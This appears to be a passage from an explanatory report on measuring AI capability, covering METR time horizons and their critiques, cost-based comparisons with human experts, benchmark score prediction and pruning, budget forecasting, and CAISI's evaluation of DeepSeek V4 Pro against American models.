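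An error that varies with task length is more serious. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours, or three doublings. If the people METR timed on the long tasks were twice as fast as those it timed on the short tasks, the 8-hour figure should be 16 hours, and the true rise is four doublings. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

Failed human attempts raise a similar problem. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 hours each and two others give up after 4 hours each. The average successful time is 2 hours, but the group spent 12 hours on two successes, or 6 hours per success. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the success rates of METR's own human testers. A 50% success rate is poor on a task that everyone finishes,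 but close to human level on one that nearly half of people fail. Horizons measured this way have grown much more steeply than METR's.

The time axis is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't have to mean steady progress in ability. Lewis raised the same objection about the Epoch Capabilities Index.

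Few tasks determine each model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours. Only 14 tasks fell in that range, so each was worth 7 percentage points of success there. The topics were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. The paper also argues that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. That is largely true of the ranking, since every model faces the same tasks and a higher average score will nearly always give a longer horizon. But the horizon also expresses performance in units of human time, which accuracy does not.

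Human time is a much less useful unit if it doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The comparisons are rough. For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR had to adjust for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests and use an entirely different method for Tesla's self-driving data. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can describe every kind of difficulty, citing the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as an example.

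Even within AI research, a time horizon measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations go through capability index scores, so some of the gap may come from that conversion rather than from METR's measurements. But METR would also expect a gap, because its tasks are self-contained and a program can check the result, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work. A time horizon is therefore better for tracking progress on one kind of task than for predicting results on another.

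### Comparing whole curves

The time horizon also leaves out what the agent costs. METR gives each agent enough tokens for its success rate to level off, then records a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, evaluators can keep that score and plot it against spending for both the agent and a person. Suppose that after x dollars of work (x is at least 1) they score

agent(x) = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(x)

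human(x) = 25 × log₁₀(x).

| Spending | $10 | $100 | $464 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 50 | 60 | 66.7 | 70 |
| Human | 25 | 50 | 66.7 | 75 |

*Human-equivalent expenditure* is the amount a person would need to spend to match the agent's score at a given budget. With $100, the agent scores 60. A person reaches 60 when log₁₀(x) is 60/25, or 2.4, so the agent's human-equivalent expenditure at $100 is about $251. The evaluator has to run the agent at only one budget, but needs the whole curve of human scores against spending.

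The *expenditure horizon* is the highest spending at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. The two curves cross where 40 = 15 × log₁₀(x), at about $464. The agent is the better buy only below that amount.

*Human-relative cost* is the human cost of reaching a fixed score divided by the agent's cost. Despite the name, a higher value means the agent is cheaper relative to a person. Reaching a score of 50 costs a person $100 and the agent $10, so the ratio is 10. The ratio falls to 2.5 for a score of 60 and 0.63 for a score of 70, where the agent costs more than the person. Evaluators who publish this ratio therefore need to state the score, unless the ratio is the same at every score.

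METR also defines the *expenditure saving*, the most money an agent can save compared with paying a person for the same result. In this example it is about $151, at a budget of about $100. A buyer who can hand over unfinished work should switch from the agent to the person at that point, because beyond it an extra dollar buys more progress from the person. The saving reflects the agent's economic value better than the expenditure horizon does, but METR finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

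The curves cross only because the agent's gains run out faster. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will pick those apples quickly and cheaply, but running it a second time won't double the harvest.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR (2026) measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model must reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than 2.

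METR estimated the cost of the human labour behind this progress. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and produced a 9.8% improvement in total. An AI model also estimated the hours behind every record, and METR scaled these estimates up because they were lower than the contributors'. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement since January 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

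Six agents then tried to beat a training-time record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and computing. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only look faster. METR therefore re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while the other four agents had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1.5%, roughly as much as one or two human contributions.

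The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

If human labour is 2.5 times cheaper than METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27 and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of it. The two models are too close for the study to establish which is better, though METR says the order of the models is roughly preserved. The $14,400 figure is also above the spending cap, so it seems to rest on the assumption that further spending on the agent would have achieved nothing. METR's more reliable result is the size of the improvement, which doesn't depend on what human labour costs.

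The quality of the agents' work also lowers its value. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but those ideas account for only 50 to 60% of the speed-up. Many of the rest were fitted too closely to this one target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data and described most of the remaining changes as "fiddling with knobs".

METR concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed little to progress on NanoGPT, where total human effort was worth about $250,000. Several things could have made the agents look worse than they were. They spent 70 to 90% of their money on experiments, probably wastefully, though METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would change the horizons much. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI. METR had tried an older starting point, but the models had memorized later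 records from their training data. The study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. It also didn't test people and agents working together, which might do better than either alone.

### Experts and models with the same computing time

An AI company's researchers often have to wait for computing time, so a researcher who needs fewer experiments is valuable at almost any salary. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well models and human experts use limited computing time. Both worked on the same eight research problems, which included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran all the experiments, so the model or expert only designed them and interpreted the results. The limit was 40 hours of use on one H100 chip. At least two of the 24 experts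 attempted each problem, and the best expert attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, for the same score.

If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 chip hours and the model first reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead. The multiplier is human-relative cost measured in chip hours instead of dollars. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert needed only 7% of o1's chip hours to match its final score.

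Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no more efficient than the experts. The comparison is demanding for the models because it sets the average of a model's six runs against the best human attempt. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human run cost $9,123, including salary.

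The best models' multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has not accelerated, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Part of this difference is expected when extra work brings diminishing returns. With the invented human curve above, raising an agent's score by a fifth, from 50 to 60, raises the human spending needed to match it from $100 to $251. Forecasters should therefore apply the 3-month figure only to the amount of compute saved.

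The problems were also cleaner than most frontier research, because models could check their progress with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component. But neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this shows more about the problems than about a difference between models and people.

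### When agents win at every budget

An expenditure horizon becomes unstable as agents' returns to spending approach those of people, because a small error in the measured slope could then change the horizon greatly. In the invented example, the agent gains 10 points per tenfold increase in spending and the horizon is $464. The horizon would be $10,000 if the agent gained 15 points and $100 million if it gained 20. At 25 points the curves would never cross, and the agent would have no finite horizon because it would win at every budget.

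Human-relative cost still works in that case. An agent that scores 40 + 25 × log₁₀(x) is 40 points ahead of the person at any given spending, and the person costs about 40 times as much for any score that both can reach. If a new agent reaches the same scores for half the money, the ratio doubles to about 80.

TasteVal's multiplier has a similar weakness, because it depends only on how soon a model reaches the expert's best score and doesn't reflect anything the model achieves afterward. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units. If Opus 5.0 were as efficient as the experts and a new model needed a third of Opus 5.0's computing time, the new model would get a multiplier of 3. This extends the scale, but each added model comparison makes the conversion to expert units less direct. When an agent reaches a score that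 no person can reach at any price, there is no human cost to divide by, so evaluators can only compare the agent with other models.

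## Testing on fewer benchmarks and at more budgets

Capability curves, cost frontiers and comparisons with people all take more testing than a single score does. Because benchmarks overlap, an evaluator may be able to infer most of a model's scores from a few of them, skip the rest, and use the savings to run those few at several budgets. There is plenty to cut, since Alibaba's Qwen3.5 launched with 40 rows of language benchmark results and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with 43. The argument is strongest for routine comparisons between similar models and weaker for the newest models and for tests of agents, where the budget often matters most.

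### Filling in a score matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3% of the table. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the empty cells in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score to log-odds (logits).
2. It rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
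3. It fits a formula to the known cells and uses it to fill the empty ones.
4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the predictions back into percentages.

The formula is

predicted value = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The model offset is how far a model's known results are above or below average, and the benchmark offset is the same for a benchmark. The two products correct for models being better at some kinds of task than others. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark its own v₁ and v₂. The program repeatedly alternates between solving for the models' values with the benchmarks' values fixed and doing the reverse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two products because adding more made predictions of hidden scores worse.

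Suppose models average 50% on a coding benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A new model is one standard deviation above average on the tests it has taken, so the offsets alone predict 73%. If its u values are 0.5 and 0.2 and the benchmark's v values are 0.6 and −0.5, the correction is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which raises the prediction to 77%.

With half of each model's known scores hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave an error of about 10 points. Some of BenchPress's error comes from the public scores, since changing the evaluation harness can move a score by more than 5 points.

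Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five most useful benchmarks to run. They chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and the programming contest rating Codeforces, which together predicted the table's scores with a median error of 3.9 points. A set restricted to cheap benchmarks did nearly as well, at 4.55. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers picked the benchmarks using the same table they then predicted and counted the five known scores as errors of zero. A model in the table has 31 known scores on average, so these zeros could make up to 16% of the errors.

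Predictions this accurate are good enough for many comparisons. In the test with half the scores hidden, BenchPress put 84% of all model pairs in the right order, and 92% of pairs that were at least 5 points apart on a benchmark. But it recovered only 72% of the models in each benchmark's true top tenth, so a buyer choosing among the leaders would still need to run the benchmarks.

### Choosing questions one at a time

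An evaluator can also save money by asking fewer questions. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues built WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted an item response model that estimates several abilities for each AI model instead of one. To test a new model, their program starts with a typical ability profile and picks the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. It then updates the profile and picks another question.

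Other things being equal, the most informative questions are those the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The information in an answer is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so one question at 50% provides about as much information as 25 questions at 99%.

After 16 questions, the program could predict scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7 points. This took 141,000 tokens, because some informative questions are long. With GPT-4o, for example, an average puzzle about faulty data tables uses 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose questions by expected information per expected token, they needed only 22,000 tokens to reach the same accuracy. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens, regardless of their information, worked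 much less well.

The 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, but 55 other models had already answered questions from all of them, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict performance on a new kind of task. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, and most of the tasks were short. A small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy when the model used reasoning.

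### Pruning a single benchmark

Adding questions to a benchmark brings diminishing returns. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if models' abilities fully explain why results on different questions correlate. If the errors left after accounting for ability correlate at just 0.01, 100 questions are worth about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 91.

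In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prune a benchmark by first removing questions that have similar wording or that the same models tend to get right. They then use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising subsets, to find a small set that reproduces the full scores. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,000 questions, a set 25 times smaller kept every model within 5% of its original rank. But random selection was almost as good for very small sets. With 50 HellaSwag questions, the prediction error was 2.3 points for the optimised set and 2.6 for a random one.

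Pruning saves less on tests of agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30 to 70% of the time, which removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. Rankings were easier to predict than scores. Even with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best of the selection methods Ndzomga compared put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of agents' full scores explained up to 90% of the variance under the easiest conditions, but at most 65% when the scaffold was new. A pruned test can therefore show which agent is better, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether an agent has passed a safety threshold.

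Ndzomga's rule also discards the tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed. New abilities that come from a new model or a larger budget are most likely to appear on those tasks, so an evaluator who wants a capability curve has to keep them.

### New models, new tasks and tuned models

Predicting a full benchmark score from a subset of questions is least reliable for models stronger than any before them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for making such predictions on 19 benchmarks. A simple method, which fits a regression on a random sample of questions to predict the missing answers, beat most of the others. But every method relied on the new model resembling earlier ones, and accuracy fell markedly for stronger models.

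They also tested a correction based on the sampled answers. In its basic form, if the regression predicts 78% on the sampled questions and the model scores 70%, the evaluator lowers the overall prediction by 8 points. This helped modestly, including with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed: at the evaluation frontier".

BenchPress did better on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using only data from older models plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. Much of that improvement may be an artefact, because known scores again counted as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so revealing ten made nearly half of its errors zero, and its median error was 0.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores, the median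 error with ten known was 5.7. The test also left out the latest releases. It supports using BenchPress for a model that is much like its predecessors, which is common, but not for one that can do something new. For example, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%, a predictor could learn almost nothing from the available scores about what would raise them.

A new benchmark has a similar problem, because it must be run on at least eight models before BenchPress's main table includes it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have not tested the method on specialised fields such as audio and robotics. Small samples can also make benchmarks look more redundant than they are. Scores on GDPval (professional work) and WideSearch (gathering information online) correlate at 0.99, but only five models have scores on both, and all five are leading models.

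Tuning models to a benchmark causes two kinds of prediction error. If a developer has trained its model for a test that the evaluator skips, the predicted score on that test will be too low. If the developer has trained for one of the five tests that the evaluator runs, the predicted scores on the skipped tests will be too high. With five equally weighted tests, inflating one score by 20 points raises the average by 4 points, and the predictions rise with it. Publishing a standard set of five tests would give developers a strong reason to train for them.

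Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against dropping a benchmark just because its scores are currently easy to infer. Running the benchmark can still reveal where a model fails, whether its training data included the questions, and how it handles new kinds of data. Benchmark results also influence what developers try to improve.

### Paying for larger budgets

Agent tests are expensive even at one budget. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That averages less than $2 per run, but a single pass through the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost as much as $2,829. Cost depends as much on the agent's set-up as on the model, and Exgentic, a project that compared agent configurations, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Higher spending often didn't improve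 scores. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

These prices cover one attempt per task. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000. Repeated attempts are useful because agents are inconsistent. On the customer-service test τ-bench, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row.

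Whether skipped benchmarks could pay for larger budgets depends on how much larger the budgets are. Suppose an evaluator normally runs 40 benchmarks at $200 each, for $8,000 in total, and decides to run only five. Assume that an agent solves 60% of the tasks in each benchmark within the standard budget and 70% within ten times that budget, and that a run stops when it succeeds. At most, one benchmark would then cost:

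| Largest budget | Calculation | Cost per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $200 | $200 |
| 10 times | 0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $2,000 | $920 |
| 100 times | 0.6 × $200 + 0.1 × $2,000 + 0.3 × $20,000 | $6,320 |

Running all five benchmarks at ten times the standard budget would cost $4,600, but at a hundred times, the original $8,000 would cover only one of them. Most of the cost comes from tasks the agent never solves, because those runs use up the whole budget.

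One long run also gives the result at every smaller budget, but only if the agent doesn't plan around its limit. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens might spend the first 2 million reading documentation. Its curve would show a failure at 1 million tokens, although the agent might have finished the task by then if it had known that was the limit. For agents that plan this way, the evaluator needs separate runs at each budget. In the example, adding runs at the two smaller budgets to the largest one costs $1,120 per benchmark, or 18% more, so there is little reason to leave them out.

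Another weakness of the plan is that curves may be harder to predict from one benchmark to another than scores are. The BenchPress table can't show whether this is true because it keeps only one setting per model. But in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, larger budgets helped much more on TerminalBench than on SWE-Bench Pro, although both test software work. Measuring only one of these curves would give an evaluator a poor idea of the other. The money is therefore better spent on a few benchmarks with very different kinds of task than on the five that best predict average scores.

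The savings are most reliable during development, when a company tests many similar versions of one model. The Pythia project, for instance, released 2,464 saved versions of its small language models, and testing all of them could cost more than training them. After release, evaluators could save money by sharing detailed results. Hugging Face notes that companies, academics and auditors often pay for nearly the same runs because most publish only a final score.

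### Forecasting results at larger budgets

An evaluator that can't afford the largest budgets can try to estimate the scores at those budgets from cheaper runs. The simplest method is to draw a straight line through the scores with the budget on a logarithmic axis. This works well for Claude Opus 5.5 on the machine-learning benchmark FrontierML. A line through its scores at $10 and $50 predicts 58.4 at $200, and the model scored 58.8.

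One success on one model is weak evidence, and the method fails when a curve bends. In the first section's invented table, a straight line through Model A's first two scores predicts 50% with 10 million tokens, but the model reached only 46%. A line through Model C's last two scores predicts 88% with 100 million tokens and an impossible 106% with a billion. Drawing the line in log-odds lowers those forecasts to 83% and 92% and keeps all forecasts below 100%, but still can't predict a plateau.

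Results for individual tasks can improve a forecast. The institute estimates that tasks that take people ten times as long need about five to ten times as many tokens. If an agent uses 3 million tokens on one-hour tasks, it would need roughly 15 to 30 million on ten-hour tasks. A cap of 10 million would make it look incapable of the longer tasks, and a straight line through its scores at smaller budgets could miss the later rise. The estimate can't show whether a larger budget would be enough for tasks that no agent has solved.

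Evaluators can check any of these methods by withholding the result from their largest budget and predicting it from those at smaller budgets. The prediction errors across many models and tasks give a rough margin of error for extrapolating to the next larger budget. That margin should widen with each further step, since the data can't rule out a plateau just beyond the largest budget tested.

### What developers report

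Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, wants developers to publish such curves. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. Longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents can all turn extra inference compute into better performance. Brown proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute, and updating both benchmarks and preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. (Preparedness frameworks are the documents in which developers set out which capabilities call for which safeguards.)

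Developers would need to state the budget behind each score, test at several budgets, and project scores at larger budgets with a margin of error. A safety framework would also have to specify how much compute an attacker could plausibly buy. If the threshold is a 50% success rate and the attacker can afford ten times the tester's budget, a model that scores 45% and is still improving as the budget grows calls for a different response from one that has levelled off at 45%.

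Reporting in 2026 falls well short of this. OpenAI showed scores against price when it launched GPT-6.2, but most of the published sources that the UK institute's researchers checked gave no token budget. The public record that BenchPress draws on has the same gap. Its sample entry for GPT-5.2 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest lists the tools, the harness, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort ("xhigh"), but not tokens or cost, for which an effort setting is a poor substitute.

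## How the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compares models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese and American models by running every model itself with the same token budget, which solves much of the problem with developers' published scores. It then merges the results into one scale and expresses the gap between the two countries in months.

CAISI is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. It also tests American models before their release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and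 xAI in May.

CAISI's clearest published comparison is its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). CAISI found that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

### Nine tests with fixed budgets

V4 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and compared it with three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains.

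| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
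| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult security puzzles. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of them and used its statistical model to estimate its results on the rest, which together gave DeepSeek's 32% in cybersecurity. In PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI also used a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on that set because of technical problems with the run.

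On tests where the model works as an agent, every model used the same simple scaffold. The budget was 1 million *weighted tokens* per task for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI took this unit from its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation with the same budgets, gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

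The formula accounts for agents sending their whole record back to the model at every turn. Each input token counts as 25% of an output token the first time the model reads it and 2% each time after that. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct tokens, with rereading bringing its total input to 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 for output, 75,000 for first reads and 194,000 for rereads, or 469,000 tokens, which is just within the smaller budget.

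The UK AI Security Institute's 50-million-token cap on security puzzles is closer to CAISI's 1 million than it looks, because the UK institute counts every token equally and CAISI does not. For an agent with this mix of reading and writing, CAISI's budget would allow about 22 million ordinary tokens. All ten models in the UK experiment were still improving at 50 million, so CAISI's cybersecurity scores would probably also rise with a larger budget.

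### Reading the combined score

CAISI computes the combined score by fitting a one-parameter item response model, which it chose for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. It then converts each AI model's estimated ability to a scale like chess Elo ratings, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds are higher by a factor of

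3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has odds of 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance. The tripling is rounded. In its July assessment, CAISI equates 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 to 1, still a 93% chance.

The individual benchmarks seem to show a much smaller gap. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, the scores of 71% and 32% differ by a factor of only about 5 in odds. The gap looks smaller because the factor of 12.5 applies to single tasks, and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose DeepSeek has a 95% chance on each task in half of a test and a 5% chance on each task in the other half, for a score of 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would have a 99.6% chance on the easy tasks and a 40% chance on the hard ones, for a score of 70%. Applying the factor directly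 to DeepSeek's overall score would give 93%.

### Three mathematics contests

The mathematics contests are the most redundant part of the suite. All four models scored at least 90% on each contest, and they ranked in the same order on all three, except that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek tied on PUMaC. CAISI limits the contests' influence by giving the five domains equal weight when it fits its statistical model, and dividing each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Each contest therefore gets about 7% of the weight, instead of the 11% it would get if all nine benchmarks were weighted equally.

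The weights also keep large benchmarks from dominating. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 tasks and OTIS-AIME has 30. If every task counted equally, SWE-Bench Verified would have 16 times as much weight as OTIS-AIME. With CAISI's weights, it has only 1.5 times as much. One OTIS-AIME problem therefore counts for about as much as 11 SWE-Bench Verified tasks.

The domain weights widen Claude Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek from 4.8 points to 7.7. Averaging all nine benchmarks equally puts Opus 4.6 at 76.9% and DeepSeek at 72.1%. With the domain weights, the averages are 70.7% and 63.1%. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 in all three contests, and with the domain weights that strength counts once instead of three times.

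But this weighting gives any test that is alone in its domain a lot of influence on the result. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each have 20% of the weight, as much as the three contests together, and DeepSeek did badly on both. A second benchmark in each of those domains would make the result less dependent on one set of tasks. Weighting also can't make a saturated test informative again. Mathematics still gets 20% of the weight, although its scores hardly separate the models.

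### From points to months

CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by plotting both groups' scores against their release dates. It fits a straight line to each country's *frontier* models, which are those that scored higher than any earlier model from the same country. The American line leads by roughly eight months. V4 fits this estimate because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

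This trend uses data from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, compared with nine benchmarks and four models in the table. The extra benchmarks link models from different years, as the shared test did in the invented example of item response theory. CAISI's July assessment lists the older tests it used for this, including Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and the security benchmark Cybench.

The scores also give a rough idea of how precise the lag estimate is. If GPT-5 would score about 800, as the match implies, then the American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. DeepSeek's score has a 28-point margin of error, which equals less than a month of progress at that pace. This margin covers only statistical error, and choosing different benchmarks could change the result much more.

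A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. At 33 points a month, the 199-point gap between DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 equals a six-month lag. If American models had improved twice as fast, the same gap would equal three months, although DeepSeek's chance of solving any given task would be no closer to that of Opus 4.6. The actual pace was uneven, and GPT-5.5 scored another 261 points above Opus 4.6 within about three months. Points are therefore more useful to an official who wants to know what each model can do, while months are more useful for estimating when Chinese developers will reach a level that American ones already have.

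### What DeepSeek V4 costs

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. GPT-5.4 mini's combined score was 51 points below V4's, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equally capable.

The cost comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so a model can't appear cheaper by stopping early on hard tasks. CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

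Part of this range may come from the structure of the prices.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for reading new text but less for writing and for rereading cached text. The agent in the weighted-token example would cost $1.36 with V4 and $1.85 with GPT-5.4 mini if all its rereading came from the cache. But a one-off question about a 100,000-token document, with a 1,000-token answer, would cost about 18 cents with V4 and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, the models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

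Leaving out failed tasks can reverse a cost comparison. Suppose two models each solve the same 60 tasks out of 100. The first costs $1 per task, while the second costs 80 cents for each task it solves and $2 for each one it fails. By CAISI's measure, the second model is 20% cheaper. But a buyer who can't tell in advance which tasks will fail has to run all 100, which costs $100 with the first model and $128 with the second. The measure also leaves out tasks that only one of the models can solve, and those tasks may be the reason to buy that model.

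The count of five out of seven is less informative than it sounds, because three of the seven benchmarks are the mathematics contests. The other four cover security, software and science. CAISI's domain weights don't apply to this count. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run failed.

CAISI's filter by price per token is also questionable because it could remove a model that charges twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens, which would make it cheaper per task. The evaluation therefore supports the claim that V4 was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on tasks both could do, but it doesn't rule out a cheaper American model of similar ability.

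CAISI found the opposite for earlier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at the time, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

### Why DeepSeek's own scores show a smaller gap

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months before it. CAISI estimates that V4 trails by about eight months. CAISI used several benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, and these account for nearly all of V4's gap with Opus 4.6.

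| Average score | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
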